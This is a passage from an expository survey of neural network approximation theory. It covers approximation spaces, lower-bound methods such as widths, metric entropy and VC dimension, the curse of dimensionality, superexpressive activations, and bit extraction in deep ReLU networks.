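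Even similar-looking hypothesis classes can require different notions of smoothness. Ditzian (2007), in *Polynomial Approximation and ωrϕ(f, t) Twenty Years Later*, explains that ordinary smoothness does not determine the rate for algebraic polynomials on [−1, 1], because they approximate better near the endpoints. For example, the half circle √(1 − x²) has infinite slope at both ends and ordinary smoothness of only 1/2. The substitution x = cos θ turns it into |sin θ| and polynomials in x into trigonometric polynomials in θ, so its approximation error falls like 1/n. The function √|x| also has smoothness 1/2, but its singularity is in the middle of the interval, and its error falls only like n^(-1/2). Ditzian surveys a measure of smoothness that compares values of f at points whose spacing is proportional to √(1 − x²) and so shrinks towards the ends. With this measure, polynomials on an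 interval have matching direct and inverse theorems again.

### Approximation spaces

We can also start from the rate and ask which targets have it. For a given exponent α, the *approximation space* of a hypothesis class contains every target f for which n^α·Eₙ₋₁(f) stays bounded as n grows. The smallest such bound is the complexity measure of f. The rate estimate then holds by definition, and what must be proved is which functions the space contains. For trigonometric polynomials, it contains exactly the functions of smoothness α.

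*Approximation spaces of deep neural networks* (Gribonval, Kutyniok and colleagues, 2019) applies this idea to networks. The general theory uses Almira and Oikhberg's conditions on the sets of models, with K(n) = cn for a fixed c, so the sum of two models of size n has size at most cn. Under these conditions, the sum of two targets with a given rate also has that rate, so the approximation space is linear.

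Bernstein's argument also carries over, with the norm of some space Y of smooth functions in place of the derivative. It requires the Y-norm of every model of budget n to be at most a constant times n^γ times the model's original norm. If the functions in Y also satisfy a Jackson estimate with the same exponent γ, then for every α below γ the approximation space coincides with a space that interpolation theory constructs between the original space and Y.

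Gribonval and colleagues measure a network's budget by its number of nonzero weights or by its number of neurons, and let the depth stay fixed or grow. On a bounded domain, the absolute value and the "leaky" ReLU, which has a small positive slope for negative inputs, give the same approximation spaces as the ReLU. Adding certain types of skip connection, which let a signal bypass an activation, doesn't change the spaces either. But with the specially constructed activations mentioned earlier, the space contains every function for every α.

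The paper compares these spaces with classical *Besov spaces*, which measure smoothness on average over the domain, so a function with an isolated jump can still have positive smoothness. In the direct theorems, networks with n weights approximate a target function with d inputs and smoothness s at a rate of n^(-s/d). When s = 1, this is the same exponent as on the grid. In the mean-square norm, ReLU networks with one input achieve this rate for s below 1.5. For the squared ReLU and ten inputs, the theorem covers s below 2.5 if the network has at least nine hidden layers.

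For ReLU networks of bounded depth, making the target smoother improves the approximation rate only up to a limit. These networks are piecewise linear along any line, and approximating a curved function with P linear pieces leaves an error of at least a constant times P^(-2). With one hidden layer, P grows at most in proportion to the number of weights, n. The rate for such networks is therefore no faster than n^(-2) for any nonzero target that has three continuous derivatives and vanishes near the boundary of the domain.

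The inverse theorems weaken as the depth grows. Bernstein's inequality holds because a trigonometric polynomial of low degree cannot oscillate quickly, but a small deep network can. Let ν be half the number of weight layers, rounded down, where the number of weight layers is one more than the number of hidden layers. A ReLU network with n weights can produce a sawtooth with n^ν teeth, up to a constant factor that depends on the depth. Gribonval and colleagues conclude that a rate of n^(-α) can guarantee smoothness s, for s at most 2, only if α is at least νs. When the depth is unbounded, no power rate, however fast, guarantees any positive smoothness.

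For one input and bounded depth, they also prove an inverse theorem, in which a rate of n^(-α) implies smoothness α/ν. With one hidden layer, ν = 1, so the exponents in the two directions agree. The two theorems still do not give an exact equivalence, because the inverse theorem measures smoothness in a weaker average than the direct one. For example, two ReLU neurons with large enough weights approximate the step function as closely as we like in the mean-square norm, so it can be approximated at the rate n^(-α) for every α, although its mean-square smoothness is only 1/2.

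Later work extends the negative results to Hölder continuity. *Sobolev-type embeddings for neural network approximation spaces* (2021) constructs, in some cases, targets whose complexity for networks is at most 1 but whose Hölder norm is arbitrarily large. In these cases, targets that are easy for networks to approximate can be arbitrarily hard by a classical measure of smoothness.

### Constants and realistic budgets

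Theorems with the same exponent can require quite different budgets. Shah and colleagues compare constants for periodic functions with slope at most 1:

| Approximation | Bound on the uniform error | Degree needed for 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Jackson's kernel, with his own estimate | 2.9/n | 290 |
| Jackson's kernel, with the exact leading constant | about 2.65/(n + 2) | about 264 |
| Theodore Rivlin's kernel | about 2.43/n | about 240 |
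| Best possible | π/(2(n + 1)) | 157 |

The first two rows describe the same polynomials, and only the analysis has improved, so part of the constant in a theorem can come from the proof rather than the polynomials. Jean Favard and, independently, Naum Akhiezer and Mark Krein proved the best possible bound. Their construction can turn a positive function into one that is negative in places, so Jackson's and Rivlin's kernels remain useful for approximating probability densities.

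The bounds in the first and last rows hold for every n ≥ 1. The bounds in the middle rows are asymptotic. Each omits a remainder that is negligible for large n, and the theorems do not specify how large n must be.

A statement that two approximation spaces are equal can also omit constants. Gribonval and colleagues show that on a bounded domain any spline activation of degree r gives the same approximation spaces as max{0, z}^r. Their proof uses up to 3^r · r! spline neurons to imitate one max{0, z}^r neuron, which is 162 for r = 3. This fixed factor does not change the exponent, but they note that the constants may matter in practice.

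For trigonometric polynomials and r derivatives, the best constant c_r in the bound c_r·M/(n + 1)^r always lies between 1 and π/2. The size M of the rth derivative can increase the bound much more. For cos 50x, M is 50^r, so the bound is c_r·(50/(n + 1))^r. However large r is, this bound is at least 1 up to degree 49, and the zero function already achieves an error of 1. No smaller bound is possible at those degrees, because the best error is exactly 1 until degree 50, when it drops to zero.

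An asymptotic rate may appear only at budgets larger than anyone uses. The function √(x² + 0.000001) on [−1, 1] has derivatives of every order, so its polynomial approximation error eventually falls faster than any power of n. But the function stays within 0.0005 of |x| + 0.0005, and Bernstein found that the error for |x| is about 0.28/n. At degree 100 the error for the smooth function is therefore between about 0.0023 and 0.0033, and someone who measured it from degree 10 to degree 100 would probably infer a rate of 1/n. The error eventually shrinks by only about 0.1% per degree, so the faster rate becomes useful only at degrees in the thousands.

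Conversely, a slow rate makes no difference for many purposes once the error is small. The error of trigonometric polynomials for cos x + |sin x|/1000 never falls faster than order 1/n, because of the kinks, but degree 1 already brings it down to 0.0005.

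## How do we know that a faster rate is impossible?

We cannot rank two hypothesis classes by comparing upper bounds on their errors, because the slower bound may only reflect a weaker proof. For example, *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks* (2016) constructs networks with W weights whose error, for functions with r bounded derivatives and d inputs, falls like W^(-r/d) up to a logarithmic factor. Splines on a fixed grid have the same exponent, so neither class looked better. *The phase diagram of approximation rates for deep neural networks* (Yarotsky and Zhevnerchuk, 2019) later proved that much deeper ReLU networks reach the exponent 2r/d for the same functions.

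To prove that one class is better than another, we need an upper bound for the better class and a *lower bound* for the worse one. A lower bound shows that, at each budget, at least one function in the target class cannot be approximated with error below a stated size, though this function may change with the budget. The four standard ways to prove lower bounds cover different kinds of model.

### A family of bumps

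Let the target class consist of all functions on [0, 1]^d whose partial derivatives of every order up to r, including the function itself, stay between −1 and 1. All four methods can use the same family of difficult targets from this class:

1. Choose a smooth bump φ that equals 1 at the origin and 0 at distance 1/2 or more. One example is exp(1 − 1/(1 − 4|x|²)) for |x| < 1/2.
2. Divide the cube into N^d cells of side 1/N with centres x₁, x₂, …, and place a copy φ(N(x − xᵢ)) in each cell. The copies do not overlap.
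3. Shrinking the bump by a factor of N multiplies its kth derivatives by N^k. We compensate by giving every bump the height h = cN^(-r), where 1/c is the largest value of any derivative of φ up to order r.
4. Multiply each bump by a coefficient zᵢ between −1 and 1 and add them all up. Call the sum f_z. It belongs to the target class, and its value at xᵢ is h·zᵢ.

Suppose we can show that models with budget m miss at least one f_z by h or more whenever N^d exceeds m. We then choose the smallest such N, which is at most 2m^(1/d), and conclude that the worst error is at least a constant times m^(-r/d).

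### Linear methods and the Kolmogorov width

A linear method fixes m functions in advance and approximates every target by a linear combination of them. Examples are polynomials, Fourier series, splines with fixed breakpoints, and networks in which only the output weights can vary. The *Kolmogorov width* of a target class is the smallest worst-case error achievable with any choice of m fixed functions. DeVore and colleagues point out that only the set of models has to be linear, so the coefficients may depend on the target in any way.

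Elementary linear algebra gives the lower bound. At the N^d centres, each of the m functions becomes a list of N^d numbers. Since m is smaller than N^d, there are numbers λ₁, λ₂, …, not all zero, such that

λ₁g(x₁) + λ₂g(x₂) + … = 0

for every model g. Let zᵢ be 1 where λᵢ is positive or zero, and −1 elsewhere. If we replace g by f_z − g, the same weighted sum equals h(|λ₁| + |λ₂| + …). It would be smaller if f_z and g differed by less than h at every centre, so every model has an error of at least h.

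The exponent r/d is exact for linear methods. On each cell of a grid, the Taylor polynomial of degree r − 1 has an error of order N^(-r), and the number of coefficients is a fixed multiple of N^d.

The Kolmogorov width does not limit methods that choose their basis functions to suit the target. Take the continuous functions on [0, 1] that rise from 0 to 1 and never fall. If we choose the breakpoints for each target, m constant pieces achieve an error of 1/(2m), since we can start a new piece each time the target has risen by 1/m. But linear combinations of m fixed functions cannot bring the worst error below 1/2, however large m is. The class contains infinitely many steep steps at different places, any two of them at distance 1. If every step could be approximated with error below some fixed number smaller than 1/2, any two approximations would also be at least a fixed positive distance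 apart, and a bounded part of a finite-dimensional space cannot hold infinitely many such functions. According to *Optimal Stable Nonlinear Approximation* (2020), researchers recognized in the 1970s that nonlinear methods could perform significantly better than linear ones.

### Parameters that depend continuously on the target

A nonlinear method with m parameters consists of an *encoder*, which chooses m numbers for each target, and a *decoder*, which turns those numbers into a function. For a network, the weights are the numbers and the architecture is the decoder.

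Without further conditions, a method with one parameter can reach any accuracy. DeVore and colleagues explain that one can choose finitely many functions so that every target is within ε of one of them, and draw a curve through them all. The only parameter is the position along the curve. Such a method would be useless in practice because a tiny change in the parameter generally produces a very different function.

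In 1989, Ronald DeVore, Ralph Howard and Charles Micchelli proposed requiring the encoder and decoder to be continuous. The smallest worst-case error under this condition is called the *continuous nonlinear width*, or manifold width. The lower bound requires only the encoder to be continuous, which means that a small change in the target changes the parameters only slightly.

The proof is easiest to follow for a linear encoder, which takes m measurements such as point values or local averages. If there are more than m bumps, some nonzero choice of coefficients makes all m measurements zero, and we can scale it so that its largest coefficient has size 1. Then f_z and −f_z have the same measurements, so the decoder returns the same function for both. The two targets differ by 2h at one of the centres, so the decoder's output is at least h away from one of them. *Nonlinear manifold approximation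 using compositional polynomial networks* (2025) describes the width for linear encoders as a benchmark for all nonlinear methods that use such encoders.

For other continuous encoders, we use the *Borsuk–Ulam theorem* instead of linear algebra. It states that any continuous map from the surface of a ball in m + 1 dimensions to lists of m numbers takes the same value at some pair of opposite points. For example, when m = 2, some two opposite points on the Earth's surface have the same temperature and air pressure at any given moment. The lists of m + 1 coefficients whose largest entry has size 1 form the surface of a cube, which we can deform into a sphere while keeping opposite points opposite. So again f_z and −f_z have the same parameters for some z, and the error is at least h for one of them. The exponent is therefore at most r/d, as for linear methods.

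In the mean-square norm this argument gives too weak a bound, because some points on the surface of the cube have only one nonzero coefficient, and a single bump has a mean-square norm of only about h/√m. Siegel (2024), in *Sharp Lower Bounds on the Manifold Widths of Sobolev and Besov Spaces*, solved this by using more than 2m bumps and a different sphere. The construction starts from an (m + 1)-dimensional space of coefficient lists in which no nonzero list has more than m zeros, then enlarges the entries and cuts them off at ±1. More than half of the bumps have full height at every point of the resulting sphere, which restores the rate m^(-r/d).

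This bound applies to a network of fixed architecture if its weights depend continuously on the target. The networks in *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks* satisfy the condition, so their exponent r/d is the best possible for constructions of that type. But the weights that minimise the error generally do not depend continuously on the target, even in shallow networks, so the bound does not rule out a faster rate for the best networks.

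### Metric entropy

A computer stores a model in finitely many bits, and b bits can represent at most 2^b different models. This limit applies to every method, continuous or not. *High-dimensional nonlinear approximation by parametric manifolds in Hölder-Nikol'skii spaces of mixed smoothness* (2021) traces the idea to Andrey Kolmogorov's work in 1955.

The *covering number* of a target class is the smallest number of balls of radius ε that together contain it, and the *metric entropy* is the base-2 logarithm of that number. If b bits are enough to describe every target to within ε, then the balls of radius ε around the 2^b possible models cover the class, so b is at least the entropy. We can also number the balls of a smallest covering and store, for each target, the number of a ball that contains it. The minimum number of bits is therefore the entropy rounded up to a whole number.

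To bound the entropy from below, let each coefficient zᵢ be 1 or −1. This gives 2^(N^d) targets, and any two of them differ by 2h at some centre. No model can be closer than h to both, so keeping the error below h for every target requires a separate model for each, which takes at least N^d bits. The worst error with b bits is therefore at least a constant times b^(-r/d). DeVore and colleagues note that this exponent, too, is exact.

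To apply the bound to a network, we have to count all the bits needed to store it. *Deep Neural Network Approximation Theory* (Elbrächter, Perekrestenko and colleagues, 2019) counts the bits for both the pattern of connections and the weights, which are rounded to finite precision. If the architecture is fixed and each weight has 32 bits, a network with W weights takes 32W bits, and the exponent of its approximation rate is at most r/d. If a weight can be any real number, it can hold unlimited information, so metric entropy puts no limit on the rate.

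Stability also limits how much information a parameter can hold. DeVore and colleagues consider decoders that change the output by at most γ times the change in the parameters, with parameter vectors of length at most 1. Suppose such a method with m parameters approximates every target to within ε/3. The parameters of two targets more than ε apart must then differ by more than ε/(3γ), and the unit ball in m dimensions contains at most (1 + 6γ/ε)^m vectors that far apart. Each parameter therefore holds at most log₂(1 + 6γ/ε) bits, which is about 9.2 bits for γ = 1 and ε = 0.01. With this limit, a stable method cannot beat the rate m^(-r/d) by more than a logarithmic factor.

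In the mean-square norm, stable methods can come close to this limit. For any target class with finite covering numbers, some encoder and decoder with γ = 2 and 26b parameters have at most three times the error of the best b-bit method. The proof does not provide a practical way to compute this encoder and decoder.

### VC dimension

The fourth method allows real-valued weights chosen in any way, but it needs information about the particular family of models. A class of functions *shatters* a set of points if, for every way of labelling the points plus or minus, some function in the class is positive at exactly the points labelled plus. The *Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension* of the class is the size of the largest set it shatters.

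For a ReLU network with a fixed architecture and W weights, the VC dimension is at most C·W² for some constant C. The bound comes from counting sign patterns. At a given input, the output is a polynomial in the weights as long as no neuron switches on or off. The signs of K polynomials of bounded degree in W unknowns form at most (aK/W)^W patterns for some constant a, which is far fewer than 2^K when K is a large multiple of W. Neurons that switch on and off add patterns, and this effect compounds from layer to layer, which can raise the VC dimension from roughly W to at most roughly W².

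The bumps turn this limit into a lower bound on the error:

1. Suppose that networks with some fixed architecture and W weights approximate every function in the target class with an error below h = cN^(-r).
2. Choose any signs zᵢ = ±1 and a network g whose distance from f_z is less than h. At each centre xᵢ the target equals h or −h, so g has the same sign as zᵢ there.
3. The signs were arbitrary, so the networks realise all 2^(N^d) sign patterns. They shatter the N^d centres, and their VC dimension is at least N^d.
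4. Therefore N^d ≤ C·W².
5. Now let N be the smallest whole number with N^d > C·W². The supposition in step 1 is then false, so for some target every network has an error of at least h. Since N is of order W^(2/d), this error is at least a constant times W^(-2r/d).

Equivalently, an error of ε requires at least a constant times ε^(-d/(2r)) weights. This matches the upper bound of Yarotsky and Zhevnerchuk, so 2r/d is the exact exponent for ReLU networks of unrestricted depth. Combined with the bound for continuous encoders, it also shows that any exponent above r/d requires weights that change discontinuously with the target.

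The VC dimension is much smaller in shallow networks than in deep ones with the same number of weights. If the depth grows at most like a power of ln(1/ε), *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks* obtains a lower bound of ε^(-d/r) weights, up to logarithmic factors, so the exponent in the approximation rate falls back to r/d. For networks of width w and depth L, *On the optimal approximation of Sobolev and Besov functions* (Yang, 2024) gives a worst-case error of order (wL)^(-2r/d), which matches the VC bound up to logarithmic factors.

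With one input and one hidden layer, we can see how accurate the method is. DeVore and colleagues prove that networks with n ReLU neurons and an added constant have VC dimension exactly n + 1, because they cannot alternate in sign at n + 2 points. A zigzag function that alternates between 1/(2n + 2) and −1/(2n + 2) at n + 2 equally spaced points from 0 to 1 has slope 1 or −1 everywhere. Any network that approximated it with an error smaller than 1/(2n + 2) would have to alternate in sign at the same points, which is impossible. A network with n neurons can join a function's values at n + 1 equally spaced points with straight lines, and if the function's slope is always between −1 and 1, the error is at most 1/(2n). With 50 neurons, the worst error for such functions is therefore between 0.0098 and 0.01.

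The VC method works for networks with any piecewise-polynomial activation, but not for every class with few parameters. Petersen's *Neural Network Theory* (2022) gives a standard counterexample, the functions sin(ax) with the single parameter a. At the points x = 1, 2, 4, 8, …, multiplying by x shifts the binary digits of a/(2π), so each digit decides whether the sine is positive or negative at one point. By choosing the digits, we can produce any pattern of signs at any number of these points, so the VC dimension is infinite. *Hyperbolic Cross Approximation* (2016) describes a width that compares all classes with the same *pseudo-dimension*, a variant of the VC dimension in which each point has its own threshold in place of zero. This width requires no continuity either.

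### A continuous function at distance 1

The same idea shows that for any class with finite VC dimension v, there is a continuous function with values in [−1, 1] that every model in the class misses by at least 1 at some point. The class cannot shatter any v + 1 points in the cube, so at least one sign pattern never occurs on them. Placing a narrow bump of height 1 or −1 at each point according to that pattern, with no overlap between bumps, gives a continuous function with values between −1 and 1. A model that differed from this function by less than 1 everywhere would produce the missing pattern, so the class contains no such model.

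ReLU networks with at most n weights have only finitely many architectures, and together they have finite VC dimension, so the result applies to them. Their worst error over the continuous functions with values in [−1, 1] is therefore exactly 1 for every n. By Almira and Oikhberg's criterion, this gives a second proof that the error of deep ReLU networks can fall arbitrarily slowly.

If we place the points on a grid with N^d > v and use cones as bumps, the function at distance 1 has a slope of about 2N. Dividing it by 2N reduces its slope to 1 and its distance from the class to 1/(2N), which is the lower bound for r = 1.

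### The curse of dimensionality

An error of ε thus requires a budget of at least a constant times ε^(-d/r) for linear methods, continuous encoders and stored bits, and at least a constant times ε^(-d/(2r)) for the weights of ReLU networks. For a fixed smoothness r, both bounds grow exponentially with the number of inputs d. This curse of dimensionality comes from the target classes themselves, so no choice of basis or encoding can remove it.

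At exponent r/d, halving the error multiplies the budget by 2^(d/r). At exponent 2r/d, it multiplies the budget by the square root of that number:

| Inputs d | Smoothness r | Budget growth at exponent r/d | Budget growth at exponent 2r/d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | × 2 | × 1.4 |
| 10 | 1 | × 1,024 | × 32 |
| 10 | 5 | × 4 | × 2 |
| 100 | 1 | × 1.3 × 10^30 | × 1.1 × 10^15 |
| 100 | 10 | × 1,024 | × 32 |

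Doubling the exponent has the same effect as halving the number of inputs. This is a large saving with ten inputs, but it does not help much with a 32 × 32 colour picture, which has 3,072. With that many inputs and r = 1, halving the error multiplies the budget by a 925-digit number at the slower rate and by a 463-digit number at the faster rate.

For functions with slope at most 1, we can also calculate the minimum number of parameters and bits. Cones of slope 1 and radius 1/(2N) have height 1/(2N), so a linear method or a continuous encoder needs at least 50^d parameters for an error below 0.01. With ten inputs, that is about 10^17. The grid of constants described earlier needs about 10^22 cells, so the best linear method needs between about 10^17 and 10^22 parameters. Any file format that can describe all such functions to within less than 0.01 needs at least 50^10 bits, or about 12 petabytes,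 for some of these functions.

For higher r, the constants are less clear. The constant c depends on the derivatives of the bump φ and can become very small when r or d is large, so the bounds may not apply to realistic budgets. *Deep ReLU neural networks in high-dimensional approximation* (2020) gives lower bounds that are explicit in their dependence on d, but for a different target class and an error that also includes first derivatives. Its proof uses another construction because bump functions were not suitable for that purpose.

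The lower bounds hold for the worst function in the target class, and classes that require more than bounded derivatives can avoid the curse of dimensionality. DeVore and colleagues therefore warn against concluding from these bounds that networks offer nothing new, since networks may have an advantage on less traditional target classes.

But a single fixed target with r bounded derivatives can also be hard to approximate. *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks* proves that, for some such target, there are arbitrarily small errors ε that a ReLU network can reach only with at least a constant times ε^(-d/(9r)) neurons, even if we choose the architecture for that target. The proof first embeds all networks with at most m neurons in one large network that has m layers of m neurons and on the order of m⁴ weights. The VC bound for this network shows that, for each ε, some target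 needs at least a constant times ε^(-d/(8r)) neurons. The proof then adds up a sequence of such targets, with rapidly shrinking coefficients, to get a single target that is hard to approximate at infinitely many values of ε. Replacing 8 with 9 in the exponent leaves room for the errors in the sum.

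## What should count as the model budget?

For functions with r bounded derivatives and d inputs, the best possible exponent in the approximation rate is r/d if we count the bits needed to store a model and 2r/d if we count the weights of a ReLU network. With some other activations, counting weights gives no rate, because a fixed architecture with suitable weights can approximate any continuous function to any accuracy.

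### Networks of fixed size

Vitaly Maiorov and Allan Pinkus proved in 1999 that, with a certain smooth, strictly increasing sigmoidal activation, a network with two hidden layers can approximate any continuous function on [0, 1]^d, and its size depends only on d. Yarotsky restates their theorem in *Elementary superexpressive activations* (2021). We can improve the accuracy by changing the weights, without adding neurons.

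With one input, a single neuron is enough. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) describes an activation σ built from a list of polynomials p₁, p₂, …, which we can take to be all polynomials with rational coefficients. Between 2i and 2i + 1, σ has the same graph as pᵢ on [0, 1], and straight lines fill the gaps. To approximate f, we choose a pᵢ close enough to f and compute σ(x + 2i), which equals pᵢ(x).

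The bias 2i is the only number that depends on f, and it can be enormous. The earlier metric entropy bound shows that keeping the error below 0.001 for every function with slope at most 1 requires at least 2^500 different models, so i has at least 151 digits for some of these functions.

Andrey Kolmogorov's superposition theorem of 1957 extends the construction to several inputs. It states that every continuous function f on [0, 1]^d is a sum of 2d + 1 terms of the form

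g(λ₁χᵢ(x₁) + … + λ_dχᵢ(x_d)), for i = 1, …, 2d + 1.

The numbers λⱼ and the continuous increasing functions χᵢ don't depend on f, but the continuous function g does. Addition is the only operation that combines different inputs. If a network of fixed size can approximate any function of one variable, we can use copies of it for g and the χᵢ, which takes on the order of d² neurons in total.

Schmidt-Hieber (2021) explains in *The Kolmogorov–Arnold representation theorem revisited* how a sum can encode several inputs at once. For example, spreading out the digits of 0.37 and 0.52 gives 0.3070 and 0.0502, and their sum, 0.3572, contains the digits of both inputs. A function g of one variable can then separate the digits and return f(0.37, 0.52). This version of the representation needs only one term, but g can jump even if f is as simple as f(x₁, x₂) = x₂. In that case, g is 0 at 0.3 but 0.99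 at 0.2999, and it gets closer to 1 as more 9s are added.

Kolmogorov's continuous version needs more than one term because every continuous map from a square to a line sends two different points to the same value. With more terms, g can still vary wildly even when f is smooth. Girosi and Poggio called the theorem irrelevant to neural networks in 1989, and Kůrková replied in 1991 that it was relevant.

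### One weight for any number of values

Yarotsky showed that the activations can be elementary. The sine and arcsine together are enough, and so are the sine and the floor function, which rounds down to a whole number. The proof for the sine and the floor function is short:

1. Divide the cube into N small cells and number them from 1 to N. The network finds the number n of the cell that contains x by rounding down the scaled inputs.
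2. Choose a weight w for which sin(w), sin(2w), …, sin(Nw) are *rationally independent*: no combination of them with rational coefficients is zero, unless all the coefficients are zero.
3. Multiply all N numbers by the same factor s and keep only the fractional parts. As s runs through the real numbers, the resulting lists come arbitrarily close to every list of N numbers between 0 and 1.
4. Rescale the target so that its values lie between 0 and 1, and choose an s whose list is close to the target's values in the N cells.

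We can try step 3 with the two rationally independent numbers 1 and √2, aiming for fractional parts near 0.5 and 0.2. Multiplying both numbers by s = 6.5 gives fractional parts of 0.5 and 0.192, and a larger factor, s = 105.5, gives 0.5 and 0.1995. The weight s can hold any number of values to any accuracy, but it generally needs more digits as the number of values or the accuracy increases.

Most activations in practical use do not allow this. Yarotsky derives this result from a theorem of Askold Khovanskii, which limits how many zeros a network of fixed size can have, whatever its weights. Such a network cannot follow a target that oscillates more often than the limit allows. The theorem applies to most activations that do not involve a sine or cosine.

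*Deep Network Approximation* (2021), by Shen, Yang and Zhang, gives a single network size that is enough to approximate any continuous function of d inputs to any accuracy. The network has 11 hidden layers, width 36d(2d + 1) and at most 5,437(d + 1)(2d + 1) nonzero parameters, which is about 1.3 million for ten inputs and 10^11 for a 32 × 32 colour picture. It uses a single activation, EUAF, which is a triangle wave for positive inputs and levels off for negative ones.

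Li, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Sobolev Approximation by Fixed-Size Neural Networks with Arbitrary Accuracy*, extended the result to derivatives. If the second derivatives of the target are bounded, an EUAF network of width 4^d(5d² + 8d + 3) and depth 2d + 5 can approximate the target and its first derivatives together to any accuracy. Smoother activations extend this to higher derivatives. The proof does not use superposition, and the width grows exponentially with the number of inputs, d. For ten inputs, the width is about 611 million, compared with 7,560 for approximating only the function's values.

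These theorems do not specify how large the weights become. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On Explicit Super-Expressive Approximation for Neural Networks*, bound the weights in a different construction, which uses the Chinese remainder theorem. They round the target's value in each cell to one of finitely many numbered levels, and give each cell a divisor that shares no factor greater than 1 with any other cell's. By the theorem, a single whole number leaves the right remainder, the number of the cell's level, for every cell. For example, 53 leaves the remainders 2, 1 and 3 when divided by 3, 4 and 5. The network computes the divisor from x, then the remainder, and then the value.

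A network of width max{d, 4} and depth 5 can approximate targets with d inputs and bounded slope to within an error of ε, and its largest weight has at most on the order of ε^(-2d)·log(1/ε) bits. For a target with one input, slope at most 1 and values between −1 and 1, and an error of 0.01, the bound with its constants included allows a weight of about 252,000 bits.

### Which exponents can ReLU networks reach?

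A ReLU network of fixed size cannot be universal, but its weights can also hold more information than a simple count of them suggests. Yarotsky (2018), in *Optimal approximation of continuous functions by very deep ReLU networks*, proved this for functions with smoothness up to 1, and Yarotsky and Zhevnerchuk extended the result to every r > 0. They consider networks with W weights and an error of order W^(-p) for all targets of smoothness r. There are three cases:

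- The exponent r/d is possible with weights that depend continuously on the target and with depth of order log W. Smaller exponents are then possible too.
- Exponents above r/d, up to and including 2r/d, are possible only if the weights change discontinuously with the target. The required depth is of order W^(pd/r − 1), up to a logarithmic factor.
- No exponent above 2r/d is possible.

The limits on the exponents follow from the continuity and VC bounds discussed earlier. The depth requirement follows from a more precise VC bound, under which a ReLU network with W weights and L layers has VC dimension at most of order W·L·log W. To reach an error of order W^(-p), the network must shatter on the order of W^(pd/r) points, so L must be at least of order W^(pd/r − 1)/log W. For example, with two inputs and r = 1, p = 1/2 requires only logarithmic depth, p = 3/4 requires depth of about √W, and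 p = 1 requires depth proportional to W, up to logarithmic factors.

The network is therefore extremely deep and narrow at the top exponent. Yarotsky and Zhevnerchuk show that an ordinary fully connected network of width 2d + 10 reaches exponent 2r/d, up to a logarithmic factor, for every r. One can choose the architecture without knowing the target's smoothness, although the weights still depend on it.

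### Bit extraction

The faster rates rely on *bit extraction*, a technique that Peter Bartlett, Vitaly Maiorov and Ron Meir used in 1998 to study the VC dimension. It packs many small numbers into the digits of one weight and uses the network's layers to unpack them.

1. Divide the cube into N^d coarse patches of side about 1/N, and divide each of these into fine patches of side about 1/M.
2. On each fine patch, approximate the target by a Taylor polynomial with an error of order M^(-r). If every fine patch had its own weights, the network would need on the order of M^d of them, which gives only exponent r/d.
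3. Arrange the fine patches within each coarse patch in a sequence of neighbours. Since the target is smooth, the coefficients on one patch nearly determine those on the next. A choice from a fixed number of corrections is enough to update them.
4. Write the corrections for one coarse patch as the digits of a single weight. This weight has on the order of (M/N)^d digits.
5. For an input x, a shallow part of the network selects the weight that belongs to its coarse patch. A deep part then extracts the digits one after another, updates the coefficients at each step, and keeps those for the fine patch that contains x.
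6. A last part evaluates the Taylor polynomial at x.

The saving comes from sharing one decoder across all coarse patches. The network needs about N^d weights for the digits and a decoder with about (M/N)^d steps. The sum of these two terms is smallest when both are about M^(d/2), the square root of the number of fine patches. The error is still of order M^(-r), so the exponent is 2r/d.

For example, take a function on [0, 1] with slope at most 1, and divide the interval into 10,000 fine patches. We round its value at the left end of each patch down to a multiple of 0.0001. From one patch to the next, the rounded value can only fall by 0.0001, stay the same or rise by 0.0001, which we write as the digits 0, 1 and 2. If we group the fine patches into 100 coarse patches, we need 100 starting values and 100 weights, each with 99 base-3 digits. The decoder has 99 steps, so the budget is proportional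 to a few hundred instead of 10,000.

To decode the weight 0.2102, written in base 3, we multiply it by 3 and get 2.102. The whole part, 2, is the first digit, and we repeat this with the remainder, 0.102. From a starting value of 0.0005, the four digits give 0.0006, 0.0006, 0.0005 and 0.0006. A ReLU network can do the rounding almost exactly, because the difference of two neurons, multiplied by a large weight, is a very steep step.

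Rounding also makes the weights discontinuous. Suppose the rounded values on three neighbouring patches are all 0.0005, but the target's middle value is barely below 0.0006. A tiny increase in the target then changes the middle rounded value to 0.0006. The digits 1, 1 become 2, 0, and if they are the first digits of the weight, the weight jumps by 2/9.

*Optimal Approximation Rates for Deep ReLU Neural Networks on Sobolev and Besov Spaces* (Siegel, 2022) extends the faster rate to targets whose derivatives are bounded only on average. Such a target can be very irregular in a few small regions, so a uniform grid may waste most of its patches elsewhere. Classical methods use smaller patches where the target is irregular, but earlier forms of bit extraction require a regular grid. Siegel found an efficient encoding for lists in which most entries are zero. For targets of smoothness s, networks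 of width 25d + 31 and depth L achieve an error of order L^(-2s/d).

The theorem covers a wide range of norms. The L_p norm of a function is the pth root of the average pth power of its absolute value, so p = 2 gives the mean-square norm and p = ∞ the uniform norm. If we measure the derivatives in the L_q norm and the error in the L_p norm, the theorem requires 1/q − 1/p < s/d. Siegel also proved that ReLU networks with the same number of parameters cannot achieve a better exponent.

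The exponent for the same ReLU networks can depend on whether we count neurons or weights. In Yang's error bound (wL)^(-2r/d) for width w and depth L, the product wL is the number of neurons, so the exponent per neuron is 2r/d. The number of weights is about w²L, so the exponent per weight is 2r/d if only the depth grows and r/d if only the width grows. A network with 100 layers of width 100 and one with 1,000 layers of width 10 have the same number of neurons and similar error bounds, but the wider network has about ten times as many weights.

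### The same networks in bits

In the numerical example, a weight with 99 base-3 digits takes 157 bits, so the 100 weights take about 15,700 bits. Storing the 9,900 corrections separately takes the same number of bits. A standard 64-bit floating-point number has 53 significant bits, enough for 33 of these digits. With such weights, each coarse patch can contain at most 34 fine patches, and the number of weights falls by at most a factor of 33. The exponent for large budgets is therefore the same as with one correction per weight.

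Yarotsky and Zhevnerchuk made this count for general r and d. The table gives orders of magnitude for an error of ε, and its last row adds the bound from Fan and colleagues:

| Network | Weights that encode the target | Bits in each | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow ReLU, exponent r/d | ε^(-d/r) | log(1/ε) | ε^(-d/r)·log(1/ε) |
| Deep ReLU, exponent 2r/d | ε^(-d/(2r)) | ε^(-d/(2r)) | ε^(-d/r) |
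| Deep, ReLU and a periodic activation | 1 | ε^(-d/r)·log(1/ε) | ε^(-d/r)·log(1/ε) |
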